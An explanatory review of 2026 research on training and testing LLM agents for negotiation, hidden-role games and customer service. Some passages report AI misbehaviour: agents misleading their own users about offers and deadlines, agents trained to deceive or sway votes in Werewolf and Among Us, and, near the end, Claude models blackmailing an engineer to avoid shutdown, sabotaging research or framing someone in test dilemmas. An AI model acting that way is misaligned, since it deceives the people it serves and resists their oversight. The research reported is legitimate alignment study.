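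In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with Meta's Llama 3.2 as every player. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or voting out every impostor, and the impostors win by killing enough of the crew. Neither the number of discussions nor their length helped predict whether the crew won. The number of players voted out did, but partly by definition, since voting out the impostors is one way to win.

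The impostors rarely told outright lies. About 91% of their deceptive statements were merely evasive, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An extra evasive statement left the odds of winning unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.00. Evasion was more common in games with more ejections, where suspicion was probably higher. So it may have helped a little in games that were already going badly, and a comparison across games would miss that. Still, 1,100 games with one model give no sign that smooth evasion wins. (Neither study finetuned its players, though other researchers have trained agents for hidden-role games with reinforcement learning.)

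### Negotiating with newer models

The agents from 2017 and 2018 could barely hold a conversation. Language models in 2026 converse well, so whether an agent can sound like a negotiator is no longer the interesting question. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining between suppliers and buyers, argues that agents should be judged by whether they advance the interests of the firms they represent, rather than by whether they bargain like humans. It therefore compares them with the best play that game theory predicts.

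Some models do well when judged by the deals they reach. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored each side by its share of the "pie", the total gain over what both sides would have had without a deal. If a seller's minimum is €60, a buyer's maximum is €100 and they settle on €85, the pie is €40 and the seller gets 62.5% of it. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie when negotiating the price of a property. It took 46.2% when negotiating a job offer with several terms, which was not significantly different from half.

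*PieArena* also had models negotiate with each other, and a language model judged their honesty and reputation. Models with a better reputation than their opponent tended to get a slightly smaller share of the pie, and models that lied more tended to get a slightly larger one. Both effects were under 2 percentage points for a typical difference between opponents. GPT-5 had one of the best reputations and was also the strongest at haggling over price.

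*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that someone reading the agents' reasoning would probably miss. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. That side's written reasoning showed that it understood the list, and by the middle of the talks about 70% of the priorities it mentioned were correct. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). The seller's result did not improve; it fell from 0.45 to 0.40, which may be chance. The seller mostly used what it knew to give the buyer what the buyer wanted.

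The researchers then had both agents write out, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, failed talks rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues got similar results with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a sensible-looking plan isn't proof of good bargaining.

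### Worse deals that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell that their agent has bargained badly. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then did all the haggling without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

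For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are fairly large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Afterwards, participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

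Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. A split of 17 to 11 among only 28 people is consistent with guessing, but also with a moderate ability to tell. People can also easily miss a few dollars' difference on a second-hand item, especially if they are happy to get rid of it. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence because they cover many deals and hardly differ.

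The project also showed that an agent's manner can have little effect on the price. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it played the part while it haggled, tipping its dusty hat and wiping away tears. Others asked for tough negotiators, but after accounting for the higher asking prices these people had set, Anthropic found that the tough instructions had no significant effect on what they sold, earned or paid. The choice of model had a larger effect than the instructions.

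In *Project Deal*, the agents couldn't consult their owners during the talks. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could, using eight recent models, seven games and 11,200 runs, with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the user. On average, the side with a user earned 13.7% more, and its agent tended to open with more aggressive offers. The gain was largest, at 35.8%, in simple haggling over a price. There was no gain in Lewis and colleagues' game of books, hats and balls, probably because a good result there depends on finding trades that suit both sides as well as on being tough.

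The users couldn't read the talks between the agents, so they relied on what their own agent told them. In 14.3% of games, that agent misled them. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48, and others invented a deadline or claimed to have sent counter-offers that they never sent. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this behaviour and the payout.

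## How to test whether an agent learned the strategy or only the manner

Most teams that finetune an agent can't score it by a game's points. They see chats that read better than before and a success rate that has hardly changed. Either the agent has learned only the manner, or the trial was too small to show a real improvement. So a team should first work out how many chats it needs to detect an improvement.

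### Why a small trial shows the better style first

Suppose raters compare chats from before and after finetuning, in pairs about the same request, and would prefer the finetuned agent 70% of the time in the long run. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The number of pairs needed is

*n* = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.7 · 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

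The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. Now suppose finetuning also raises the success rate from 60% to 65%. The number of episodes needed for each agent is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.65 · 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

Detecting the gain in success takes about 31 times as many chats as detecting the gain in preference. The gain in success is a quarter as large (5 points against 20), which multiplies the number of chats needed by 16. That number roughly doubles because the team has to estimate two success rates, but only one preference rate to compare with a fixed 50%. With only 47 chats for each agent, the team would have about an 8% chance of detecting the gain in success, so it would probably conclude that finetuning had improved only the style, even though both gains were real.

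Running both agents on the same requests reduces the number needed to detect a difference in their success rates. McNemar's test uses only the requests where the two agents' results differ. If finetuning turns 10% of the requests from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail, the test needs about 470 requests instead of 1,470. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for pass/fail results.

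Published trials are often too small for the differences they report. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot arms trained by imitation. Its 40 attempts gave a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, so the study couldn't distinguish two robots whose success rates were less than about 25 points apart. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 problems. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a three-point gain from a single run before and after finetuning may be luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the differences between methods reported in nine papers on improving agents automatically. Confirming the median difference, 3.4 points, would take 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark.

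The HumanBench study, *From Tasks to Turns* (October 2026), is a good example of measuring naturalness and outcomes separately. Wang, Su and colleagues finetuned a small model to write the kind of instructions that people give an agent while it works, then asked ten experienced evaluators which of three candidates sounded most human. The evaluators made 131 choices, excluding exchanges that also appeared in the finetuning data. They picked the finetuned model 41.2% of the time, the real person 32.1% and a model that had only been prompted 26.7%. The finetuned model's lead over real people, 54 choices to 42, could easily be chance.

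Wang and colleagues measured outcomes by restarting tasks from saved points before and after an instruction and comparing the final results. HumanBench, their set of 85 sessions with real users, gave 506 valid comparisons. The result was better after the instruction in 9.7% of comparisons, worse in 9.5% and the same in the rest. But real people wrote those instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the finetuned model's human-sounding instructions would have helped.

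The tests below need fewer cases than a comparison of overall success because they focus on situations where manner and strategy lead to very different moves. About 20 cases per agent are enough to distinguish an agent that makes the right move 90% of the time from one that makes it 50% of the time.

### Change the facts and keep the conversation

One test starts with a chat about an unwanted toaster that arrived 12 days ago. The tester changes the delivery date in the shop's records to 41 days ago and leaves the customer's messages as they are. An agent that learned Marta's strategy will offer store credit, while one that learned only her manner will issue the refund again. As a control, the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the customer's spelling. An agent that changes its move after both edits is unstable and hasn't learned the strategy.

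In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) edited one field of a record in each of 83 customer service cases from τ²-Bench, so that the company's rules required a different tool call. They tested fast models that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and separately asked the models about the facts of the edited cases. Four of the models answered every question correctly but changed their tool call in only 22% to 57% of cases. The best model in the study changed it in 72% and never changed it after an irrelevant edit. Models that reason first may do better. The separate questions are worth copying because they show whether the agent missed the changed fact or read it correctly and still chose the wrong action.

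In a game, the equivalent is to change the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Twelve models responded to a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

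Only the model trained to reason put its threshold in the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were playing the familiar game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. The fixed series of offers mattered because an overall rejection rate can mislead. A model that rejects every offer gets at least six of the nine right without understanding the payoffs.

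The refund team can use a series too, by setting the delivery date to 5, 20, 29, 30, 31 and 45 days ago. If the agent has learned the strategy, refunds will stop abruptly after day 30. The team can then change the limit in the agent's instructions to 14 days. An agent that still gives refunds up to day 30 has learned Marta's rule from her chats, not only her manner, but it has the separate problem of not following its instructions.

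The reverse test keeps the payoffs and changes the story. The moves should stay the same, but they often change. Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed games played by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, and found that the models could choose differently when a story with the same payoffs was about friends instead of business. Reversing the order in which the two possible actions were listed cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model that Bin Tareaf tested.

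### Score the decision alone

The next test is to stop some held-out chats just before a decision, give the original and finetuned agents the same history, and score only their next move. The finetuned agent has learned at least some strategy if its decisions improve along with its messages, but only manner if just the messages improve.

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, using four small models finetuned on customer support conversations written by two copies of GPT-5. A judge scored 542 decisions from held-out conversations.

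| Average over four models | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Messages judged correct | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| Tool calls judged correct | 17.8% | 23.7% |
| All turns judged correct | 28.5% | 47.7% |
| Tool calls exactly matching the reference | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The third row looks like a broad improvement, but most of it comes from the messages, which made up 376 of the 542 turns.

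In the study, this test started every decision from a correct history, so it could miss failures that arise when a model has to continue from its own earlier turns. When the finetuned models had to do that, they completed 11 of 308 workflows that needed tools, and a judge who also looked for wrong answers and broken rules passed none of them. Some of these failures may not be the models' fault, because the check accepted only the exact tool call in the reference and the simulated customer's lines were fixed in advance.

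The choice of decisions matters as much as their number. On Marta's own chats, an agent that always refunds would score 98%. The customer service test by Deng and colleagues has a better mix of cases. In 71 of its 132 cases the agent must approve or refuse by rule, and in 34 it must pass the case on. In the rest, the customer misremembers a fact, needs an identity check, or may change the right answer by continuing to push. The team should also stop chats at different stages. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real ones, stops them 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

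Some decisions have more than one good answer. In the customer service cases from the study by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer 16.7% of the time when a tool call was expected, usually when the customer had just confirmed the change. These messages were scored as errors, though most were only overcautious. A team that doesn't mind a second confirmation should accept both actions.

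### Rewrite both agents in one style

An evaluator can test why raters prefer the finetuned agent, without relying on style control, by having another model rewrite both agents' messages in the same neutral style and showing the pairs to new raters. If 70% of the original raters preferred the finetuned agent but only about 50% of the new raters do, the original raters were responding to manner. If the figure stays near 70%, raters prefer something in the content, which may be better decisions but may also be a generous refund that breaks the rules.

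*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied why models that act as judges favour their own answers by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing models' answers in a humorous style. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's self-preference, on the study's measure, fell from 8.4% to 5.9%, so style explained only part of the bias.

The model that judges the answers shouldn't also rewrite them into a neutral style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had judges paraphrase a competitor's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge's own. The judges then favoured their own answers more than before, apparently because they now chose the answer whose content they agreed with. So even when the text is neutral, a model judge may favour an answer because it agrees with it, whether or not the answer is correct.

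A program should confirm that the rewriting left every amount, date and promise unchanged. The team should also show judges each pair in both orders. But in Soumik's experiments, the order shifted judges' preferences by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than formatting usually did.

### Swap the moves and the wording

Rewriting a finished chat can't change how the customer responded. To see how wording affects the customer's responses, the team needs new chats in which one version of the agent picks the moves and the other words them. The first might produce `refund(order=4471, amount=40)` or "ask for a photo", and the second turns this into a message. He et al. built their negotiation agents with this division, but an ordinary agent needs some extra code to separate the two steps. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, divides its simulated opponent in the same way, with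 a program setting the price before a language model writes the message.

If success depends on which version chose the moves, regardless of which version worded them, finetuning has changed the strategy. It has changed the manner if ratings depend on the wording and success barely changes. Success could also depend on the wording, which would mean that the manner contributes to success.

Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*, trained a small tutoring model to choose among six kinds of help, such as a hint or a worked example, and to write that help. They then passed only its choices to GPT-4.1-mini, which did the writing. With these choices, students simulated by language models solved 7.3 percentage points more of the mathematics problems than when GPT-4.1-mini always gave the best single kind of help. So the small model had learned something about when to use each kind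 that didn't depend on its own wording. Human students may respond differently.

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) uses random decisions as a control. Models wrote replies to pupils' mistakes based on an expert's decisions, their own decisions or random ones, and teachers compared the replies without knowing the source. The refund team could add the same control to its test. If random moves do no worse there, either the requests are too easy or the measure doesn't depend on the moves.

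It is hard to change the wording without changing the move. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one editor that could change only the wording and another that was free to change the move. They then sampled a partner's reply to each version. They told the first editor to preserve the meaning but did not automatically check that it did. For refunds, a program can at least compare the tool calls and the amounts in the two versions.

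### Start where Marta never was

Finally, the team should start the agent in a situation that isn't in the demonstrations, such as just after it has looked up the wrong order. An agent that learned only Marta's manner will keep talking politely about the blender, while one that learned her strategy will notice the mismatch and look up the right order. The team should give Marta the same cases, because some may be hard for anyone.

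In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 2,250 starting points from the failed runs of six agents that operate desktop software. An agent took over at a point up to 25 steps after the mistake and was not told about it. One of the six, Kimi-K3, solves 66.9% of the tasks in an existing benchmark from a clean start, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Those runs were on longer tasks, so the gap partly reflects difficulty. Errors took a median of 17 steps to become obvious, so the refund team should also start some chats several turns after the mistake.

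If a team has no failed runs to start from, it can create a problem. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gives the agent outdated or incomplete information while leaving the real state unchanged, then compares runs from the same point with and without a recovery step. For the refund agent, the team could supply an old copy of the order record.

The team should report how often each agent recovers, not only which one does better. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as 20% and 10%. A finetuned agent that recovers 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the old one, still leaves most customers stuck.

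### Diagnosing the refund agent

The numbers here are invented. The shop runs the original and finetuned versions of its agent on the same 200 requests, half of them due a refund and half due something else, such as store credit. Raters prefer the finetuned agent's chats 70% of the time, but both versions settle 124 requests correctly. The finetuned agent gets 20 requests right that the original got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the original got right. The margin of error on the change in success rate is about ±6 percentage points, so the team can't rule out a small gain and goes on to the tests.

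| Test | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to store credit when the date moved to day 41 | 46 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Changed its decision when only the spelling changed | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Gave the new delivery date correctly when asked | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Right decision at a fixed point, refund due | 81 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Right decision at a fixed point, refund not due | 51 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
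| Settled the request after looking up the wrong order | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

The finetuned agent can read the date but seldom acts on it. It now refunds nearly everyone, so it makes more correct decisions than before when a refund is due and fewer when it isn't. It is no better than before at recovering from a wrong order number, which Marta does in 48 of the 50 cases. When both versions' messages are in a neutral style, raters prefer the finetuned agent only 52% of the time.

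The team then swaps the moves and the wording.

| Moves from | Wording from | Settled, refund due | Settled, refund not due | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | Old agent | 76 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 2.9 |
| Old agent | Finetuned agent | 76 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 4.2 |
| Finetuned agent | Old agent | 95 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 3.0 |
| Finetuned agent | Finetuned agent | 96 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 4.3 |

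How natural the dialogue sounds depends almost entirely on who words the messages, while the outcomes depend on who picks the moves. Finetuning therefore changed the agent's moves, although this didn't show in the total, which stayed at 124. The agent learned Marta's manner and her most common move, but not the 30-day rule behind that move, probably because her chats included so few late requests.

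If the agent had instead switched to store credit reliably after day 30 but couldn't recover from a wrong order number, it would have learned Marta's strategy for the situations she met, but not how to handle its own mistakes. If it had done well on every test while overall success stayed at 124, the team should suspect that the answer key is wrong, or run more requests.

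## Training on outcomes and on reasons

Putting more weight on the refund agent's decision tokens, or using a teacher that imitates the agent's style as in WebKD, would help the agent copy Marta's decisions more closely. But her chats include so few late requests that even an agent that copied her perfectly could refund everyone. The team has to change what the agent learns from, by keeping only the chats that went well, rewarding the agent for results, or adding the reasons behind Marta's decisions.

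### Keeping only the dialogues that succeeded

Filtering is the simplest option because it needs only a record of each chat's outcome. The developer removes the failed chats and finetunes on the rest as usual.

In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues tried this on dialogues between two language models. A 7-billion-parameter model played the agent, in roles such as a doctor or a tavern owner, and had to lead a client through a fixed series of questions. A larger model played the client. The researchers generated about 9,000 dialogues, finetuned the agent on different subsets of them, and ran 100 new dialogues with each version.

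| Dialogues used for finetuning | Share kept | Steps completed | Dialogues finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | – | 2.15 | 26% |
| All | 100% | 2.22 | 29% |
| A random tenth | 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| Those that had finished | 26% | 2.22 | 26% |
| Best 5% by share of steps completed | 5% | 2.54 | 36% |
| Best 1% by share of steps completed | 1% | 2.31 | 29% |

With 100 dialogues per version, the rise from 26% to 36% could be due to chance, but the human ratings are consistent with it. Nine people judged 20 dialogues from each of five versions and usually rated the agent trained on all the dialogues below the untrained one. They rated the agent trained on the best 5% above the others on five of six questions.

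Keeping only finished dialogues for training didn't help, probably because a dialogue can finish even when the agent hasn't done its job. Dana thanked the second refund agent and left, although it had never sent her money. The strictest filter left only about 90 dialogues, which may have been too few to learn from.

Finetuning only on dialogues with at least five completed steps raised the agent's automatic score, but people rated the agent no better than the baselines on success or overall quality. A program counted a step as completed when the agent's words were close enough to a reference sentence, so the count partly measured wording. A shop can avoid this by using its records to filter dialogues.

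Filtering also shifts the agent towards moves that work. In the earlier example of a faulty toaster on day 41, 90% of clerks offered store credit, which was right half the time, and 10% asked for a photo, which was right nine times in ten. Among the successful chats, the share that asked for a photo is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%

An agent that copies those chats perfectly will ask for a photo 17% of the time instead of 10%. If it then handles new requests and the developer filters and trains again, the share rises to 26%, and it exceeds 50% in the fourth round. In practice, Ulmer and colleagues got small gains from repeated rounds at first, but training became unstable when too few dialogues passed the filter.

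Filtering by outcome keeps lucky decisions as well as good ones, and almost all of Marta's chats would pass. The agent would keep refunding everyone unless the team also added late requests to the training data.

### How a reward for the result reaches a single turn

Outcome training turns these rounds into a continuous process and learns from failures as well as successes. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same request several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward *R*. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which says how much better it went than the others:

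*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the case of the unwanted toaster on day 41. It correctly offers store credit in two attempts, for a reward of 1 each, and gives a refund in the other six, for a reward of 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

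The word "Hi" in a correct attempt gets the same push of 1.73 as the decision. But if the agent opened all eight attempts with "Hi", the pushes on that word cancel out, since 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is about 0. The offer of store credit appears only in the correct attempts, so its pushes add up. Supervised finetuning gives the agent credit for copying Marta's greeting whether or not the greeting affects the result.

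Training on outcomes works less well in long dialogues. If the agent does well on turn 3 and ruins the case on turn 9, training discourages both turns. Such errors average out over many attempts, but the agent needs more attempts when the dialogue has more turns or when other people's choices also affect the result.

The agent also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, so an agent that never succeeds can't start learning. Verma, who trained such models on one or a few graphics cards, recommends finetuning on demonstrations first, then giving partial credit if the reward still stays at zero. It also helps to check that the program can read the agent's answers.

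### Dividing the credit among utterances

Another remedy is to score each turn. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, did this in SOTOPIA, the environment where two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o read each finished dialogue and estimated how much each utterance had contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward for utterance *t* is

*rₜ* = *G* · *αₜ*

where *G* is the score for the whole dialogue and *αₜ* is the utterance's contribution. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 earns 4.5 in a dialogue that scored 9, and 1.5 in one that scored 3. The researchers calculated such rewards for reaching the goal, for building the relationship and for finding things out, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

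During training, the agent needs a reward before the rest of the dialogue exists, so the researchers trained a second model to predict it from the conversation so far. They first trained the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, to copy GPT-4o's dialogues, then trained it with GRPO on single turns. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for goal completion, out of 10, on the 14 hardest tasks.

| Training | Goal completion |
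|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4o's dialogues | 6.76 |
| SOTOPIA-π, the earlier method | 6.84 |
| Every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 |
| The utterances share out the full score | 6.74 |
| Each utterance scored separately, goal only | 7.21 |
| Each utterance scored separately, all three rewards | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the score of the whole dialogue produced a worse agent than copying did. Hindsight also mattered, since the final agent scored only 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing what came next.

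GPT-4o rated the SOTOPIA-π agent 8.99 for believability and the best agent 9.01. A team that measured only believability would have seen almost no difference between them.

These scores come from GPT-4o, and the gain was smaller when people did the rating. They rated goal completion at 5.41 for the SOTOPIA-π agent, 5.80 for the agent rewarded only for the goal and 5.89 for the agent with all three rewards. The total gain was 0.48, half the gain in GPT-4o's scores, and the two extra rewards added only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent hadn't learned to exploit its judge, because the gains persisted with five judge models and five partners. But the judge models may share biases that people don't have. The refund team has an advantage because the shop's records can supply *G*, so the team needs a model only to divide the credit.

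### Rewarding wins or rewarding inference

Outcome training is hard in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a version of Mafia, because the result depends on what the other players believe and do. The first experiment in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained one player and left the models playing the others unchanged. The trained player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise, and its role varied from game to game.

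The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Deception, a game about interpreting murder clues, it reached 0.75 and fell back to 0.50. In Avalon, where players vote on teams for missions that hidden evil players try to sabotage, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25. Secret Hitler had the best result, about 0.63 at the end, perhaps because its elections and policies leave clearer evidence of who is on which side. Each figure is an average over the games in one training step, so some of the peaks may have been due to luck.

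Zhang and colleagues then rewarded a skill that winning depends on. The agent read part of a game and named the werewolves or, in Avalon, each player's side. A program compared its answer with the true roles. The table shows accuracy early and late in training.

| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
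| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |

All four models improved in both games. The gains appeared again in four separate runs of the Werewolf task, ranging from 15 to 36 percentage points.

Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned to use evidence in Werewolf. Training raised its score for finding the werewolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three days, when it had much more evidence. If it had learned only the answer format, its score would have risen by about the same amount on every day.

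Rewarding only wins did work for one role, Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the very end by identifying Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. When the trained player was always the Assassin, its reward rose steadily, while the rewards for Merlin and two other roles stayed noisy. Much of the Assassin's result depends on identifying Merlin, so a win is fairly direct feedback on that decision. The trained Assassin also said much less. It briefly agreed with people during the missions and focused on identifying Merlin, so its conversation became less interesting as its play improved.

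Training can also reward dialogue for its effect on other players. In one Avalon task, the other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the trained agent and voted again. The reward depended on whether the second vote produced the agent's target outcome and how many players the message had swayed. Over training, the share of votes with the target outcome rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models. In a Werewolf task where the agent had to turn votes away from a werewolf, the gains ranged from 2 to 29 points.

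Trying to persuade other players can make an agent win less often if it infers their roles poorly. Before any training, a good-side team run by Qwen3-4B won 21% of its Werewolf games. It won 12% when the prompt also asked the players to plan how to influence others, and 34% when the prompt asked them to write down their beliefs about the roles as well. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying before training.

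### Full games and their ratings

In the last experiment, one model controlled every player on a side. It was rewarded for correct inference, influence and intermediate results such as voting out a werewolf, and penalized for unreadable answers or revealing secret information. The win rate rose even though the model got no reward for winning.

| Game | Win rate early in training | Win rate late in training |
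|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | about 25% | nearly 100% |
| Werewolf, nine players | about 10% | 95–100% |
| Avalon | near 0% | 65–75% |

The trained nine-player team also played 100 games against werewolves played by each of nine different models. It won 72% to 96% of its games against each model, so it had learned more than how to beat its practice partner.

Comparing these win rates with those from the first experiment would put rewarding wins at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained only one player in that experiment. The new reward was also still close to the outcome, since voting out werewolves is most of what it takes to win. A fair test would train a whole team on wins alone. Zhang and colleagues tried this only in preliminary runs and dropped it because it was unstable.

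Raters then scored complete nine-player games from 1 to 5. They could see everyone's role and the good players' private beliefs, but did not know whether the team had been trained.

| What they rated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Inference about roles | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

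Strategy scores improved about three times as much as human-likeness scores, the reverse of what imitation tends to produce. The gain in human-likeness was too small to rule out chance. The trained agents still scored poorly on strategy, at 2.38 out of 5, and they still repeated accusations and wrote mechanical messages. The paper describes the raters as human, but it also mentions an evaluator model and checks for overlap between that model and the opponents, so a model may have given many of the scores.

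### Keeping the agent's language human

Outcome training can also make an agent's language worse, a problem known as language drift. If two sentences earn the same reward, training doesn't favour the more natural one, and the agent can come to rely on a strange phrase that happens to work on its practice partner. This is how the Craigslist agent came to open nearly every negotiation with the same sentence.

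The usual remedy is to mix in supervised updates, as Lewis and colleagues did with human dialogues on every fifth update. The combined loss is

*L* = *L*_outcome + *μ* · *L*_supervised

where *μ* sets how much the human examples count. Another option, which Zhang and colleagues used, is to add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*L* = *L*_outcome + *β* · *D*_KL(*π* ‖ *π*_start)

The penalty needs no human dialogues during training, but it can only preserve language that was already good. Supervised updates on good examples can also improve the language.

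Both remedies can limit changes to the agent's strategy as well as its wording. Suppose the starting agent refunds 98% of late requests that should get store credit, and a correct decision earns a reward of 1. Under the formula used for search that stays close to human play, the best penalised policy offers store credit 99.8% of the time if *β* is 0.1, 36% if it is 0.3, and 5% if it is 1. (GRPO rescales rewards, so its values of *β* aren't comparable with these.) If the penalty is too strong, the agent would keep Marta's English but would also keep refunding late requests as she does.

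Mixing in Marta's chats has the same drawback, since nearly all of them end in a refund. The team can leave the decision tokens out of the supervised loss, so that her chats maintain the agent's wording while the outcome reward trains its decisions. The team should then check both the wording and the decisions, because they still have to match.

### Demonstrations with reasons

Marta's log also lacks the reasons for her decisions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to add reasons to demonstrations, though in ethics rather than customer service. They put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

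The researchers first finetuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it faced very similar dilemmas and always resisted the temptation to misbehave. This only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to work openly within the rules and admit uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The model again did the right thing in every transcript, but it more often explained its values and weighed its options.

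| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Both sets of similar dilemmas showed the same kind of action, so the large difference between them must come from the rest of the text. The results were similar when the researchers gave each version the same number of transcripts.

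The last row is the most surprising because in that data the model only advises a user who faces the dilemma, whereas in the tests the model has to act. Training on advice wasn't enough by itself. In the full process, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%.

Training on similar dilemmas improved the score on the dilemma test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. It also made the test less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

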